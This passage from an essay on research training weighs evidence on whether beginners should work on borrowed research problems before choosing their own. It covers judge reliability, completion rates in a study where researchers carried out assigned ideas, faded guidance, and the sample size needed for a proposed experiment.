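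Nanda's stars are the same kind of judgement. He knew his field well and was judging problems rather than new methods, so his opinions may be more reliable than those scores. Even so, a newcomer torn between two plausible entries would probably learn more from a few days' work on one of them than from agonising over the choice.

Another reason for caution is that judges disagree with each other. In the art experiment, the reliability of one judge's rating of originality was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If r is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the average of k judges is

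R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five judges, R rises to 0.69. Researchers may agree more about experiments than critics do about drawings, but a newcomer who emails one expert about an idea should still treat the answer as one opinion. Asking a chatbot as well won't necessarily make up for the lack of other experts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

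The experiment by Si and colleagues also provides a completion rate for people working on assigned ideas, which the trackers for Nanda's list couldn't. Of the 66 participants, 43 (65%) finished. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the other 22 had personal reasons. The participants were experienced researchers, with an average of about 15 publications each, and were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, or about $2,660 for an average project. If about a third of paid, experienced researchers drop out, a high dropout rate among unpaid beginners wouldn't prove that their list was bad. Most of Nanda's A-rated problems should take less than 100 hours, though, which ought to help beginners finish.

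Participants still had a lot to decide, and made about three kinds of change to each idea, such as replacing a dataset or model, adding a stronger comparison or filling in missing settings. One of the AI system's ideas relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Working on somebody else's idea can therefore teach scoping even when it gives no practice in choosing a problem. Si and colleagues also let participants keep their projects, and several developed them into papers.

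No participant in this experiment worked on their own idea. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random so that participants couldn't pick the ones they considered best. To measure the effect of choice, the experiment would need another group with the same pay and deadline that was free to choose.

### Guidance that comes first and fades

Nanda's advice to borrow problems first and choose them later assumes that beginners need most help at the start. Educational psychologists study a similar approach with worked examples. A learner reads a complete solution, then fills in one missing step in the next, then two, until they solve a whole problem alone. The teacher still supplies every problem, so success with this method would be evidence about learning to solve problems, but not about whether people who receive ready-made questions eventually learn to find their own.

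The microscopy course is closer to research. Students first learn to use the microscopes, grow cells and prepare samples. After a comprehensive midterm exam, they begin independent projects chosen from the teachers' list. After four years, the teachers believe that this order reduces the strain on instructors, because students have the basic skills by the time they work independently. The teachers are judging their own course, and they don't compare it with a class that chose projects from the first day.

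The studies of PhD and art students are compatible with a beginner spending two months on borrowed problems, but not with doing so for years. In *Early career training and development of academic independence*, freedom during the PhD predicted later rank, while freedom during the first postdoctoral job added little, which is a reason not to postpone choice for many years. But both groups of students had learned the basic techniques before anyone measured how they chose. Japanese students normally complete a two-year master's programme before the PhD, usually in the same laboratory, and the art students had at least two years of training.

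A list's author could build fading into the entries by specifying less in each one. The first problem in a category might specify the question, model, method and stopping point. The second could omit the stopping point, the third could also omit the method, and the fourth could give only an area and leave the reader to choose a question. Nanda's ratings from A to D already roughly follow this pattern, but he didn't design them as a sequence.

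A programme could test such a sequence against free choice. It would randomly give half its participants the four entries and let the others choose their own problems throughout, then ask everyone to propose a new project. Judges would score the proposals without knowing which group each came from. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation, the number of people needed in each group is about

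n = 15.7 / (0.5² × R)

where R is the reliability of the scores. If judges of research agreed about as well as the art judges did, the programme would need about 91 people per group with five judges, or just over 200 with one. Since ratings of written ideas say so little about how they turn out, participants would also have to carry out their proposals. A limit of two weeks per project would keep that affordable.
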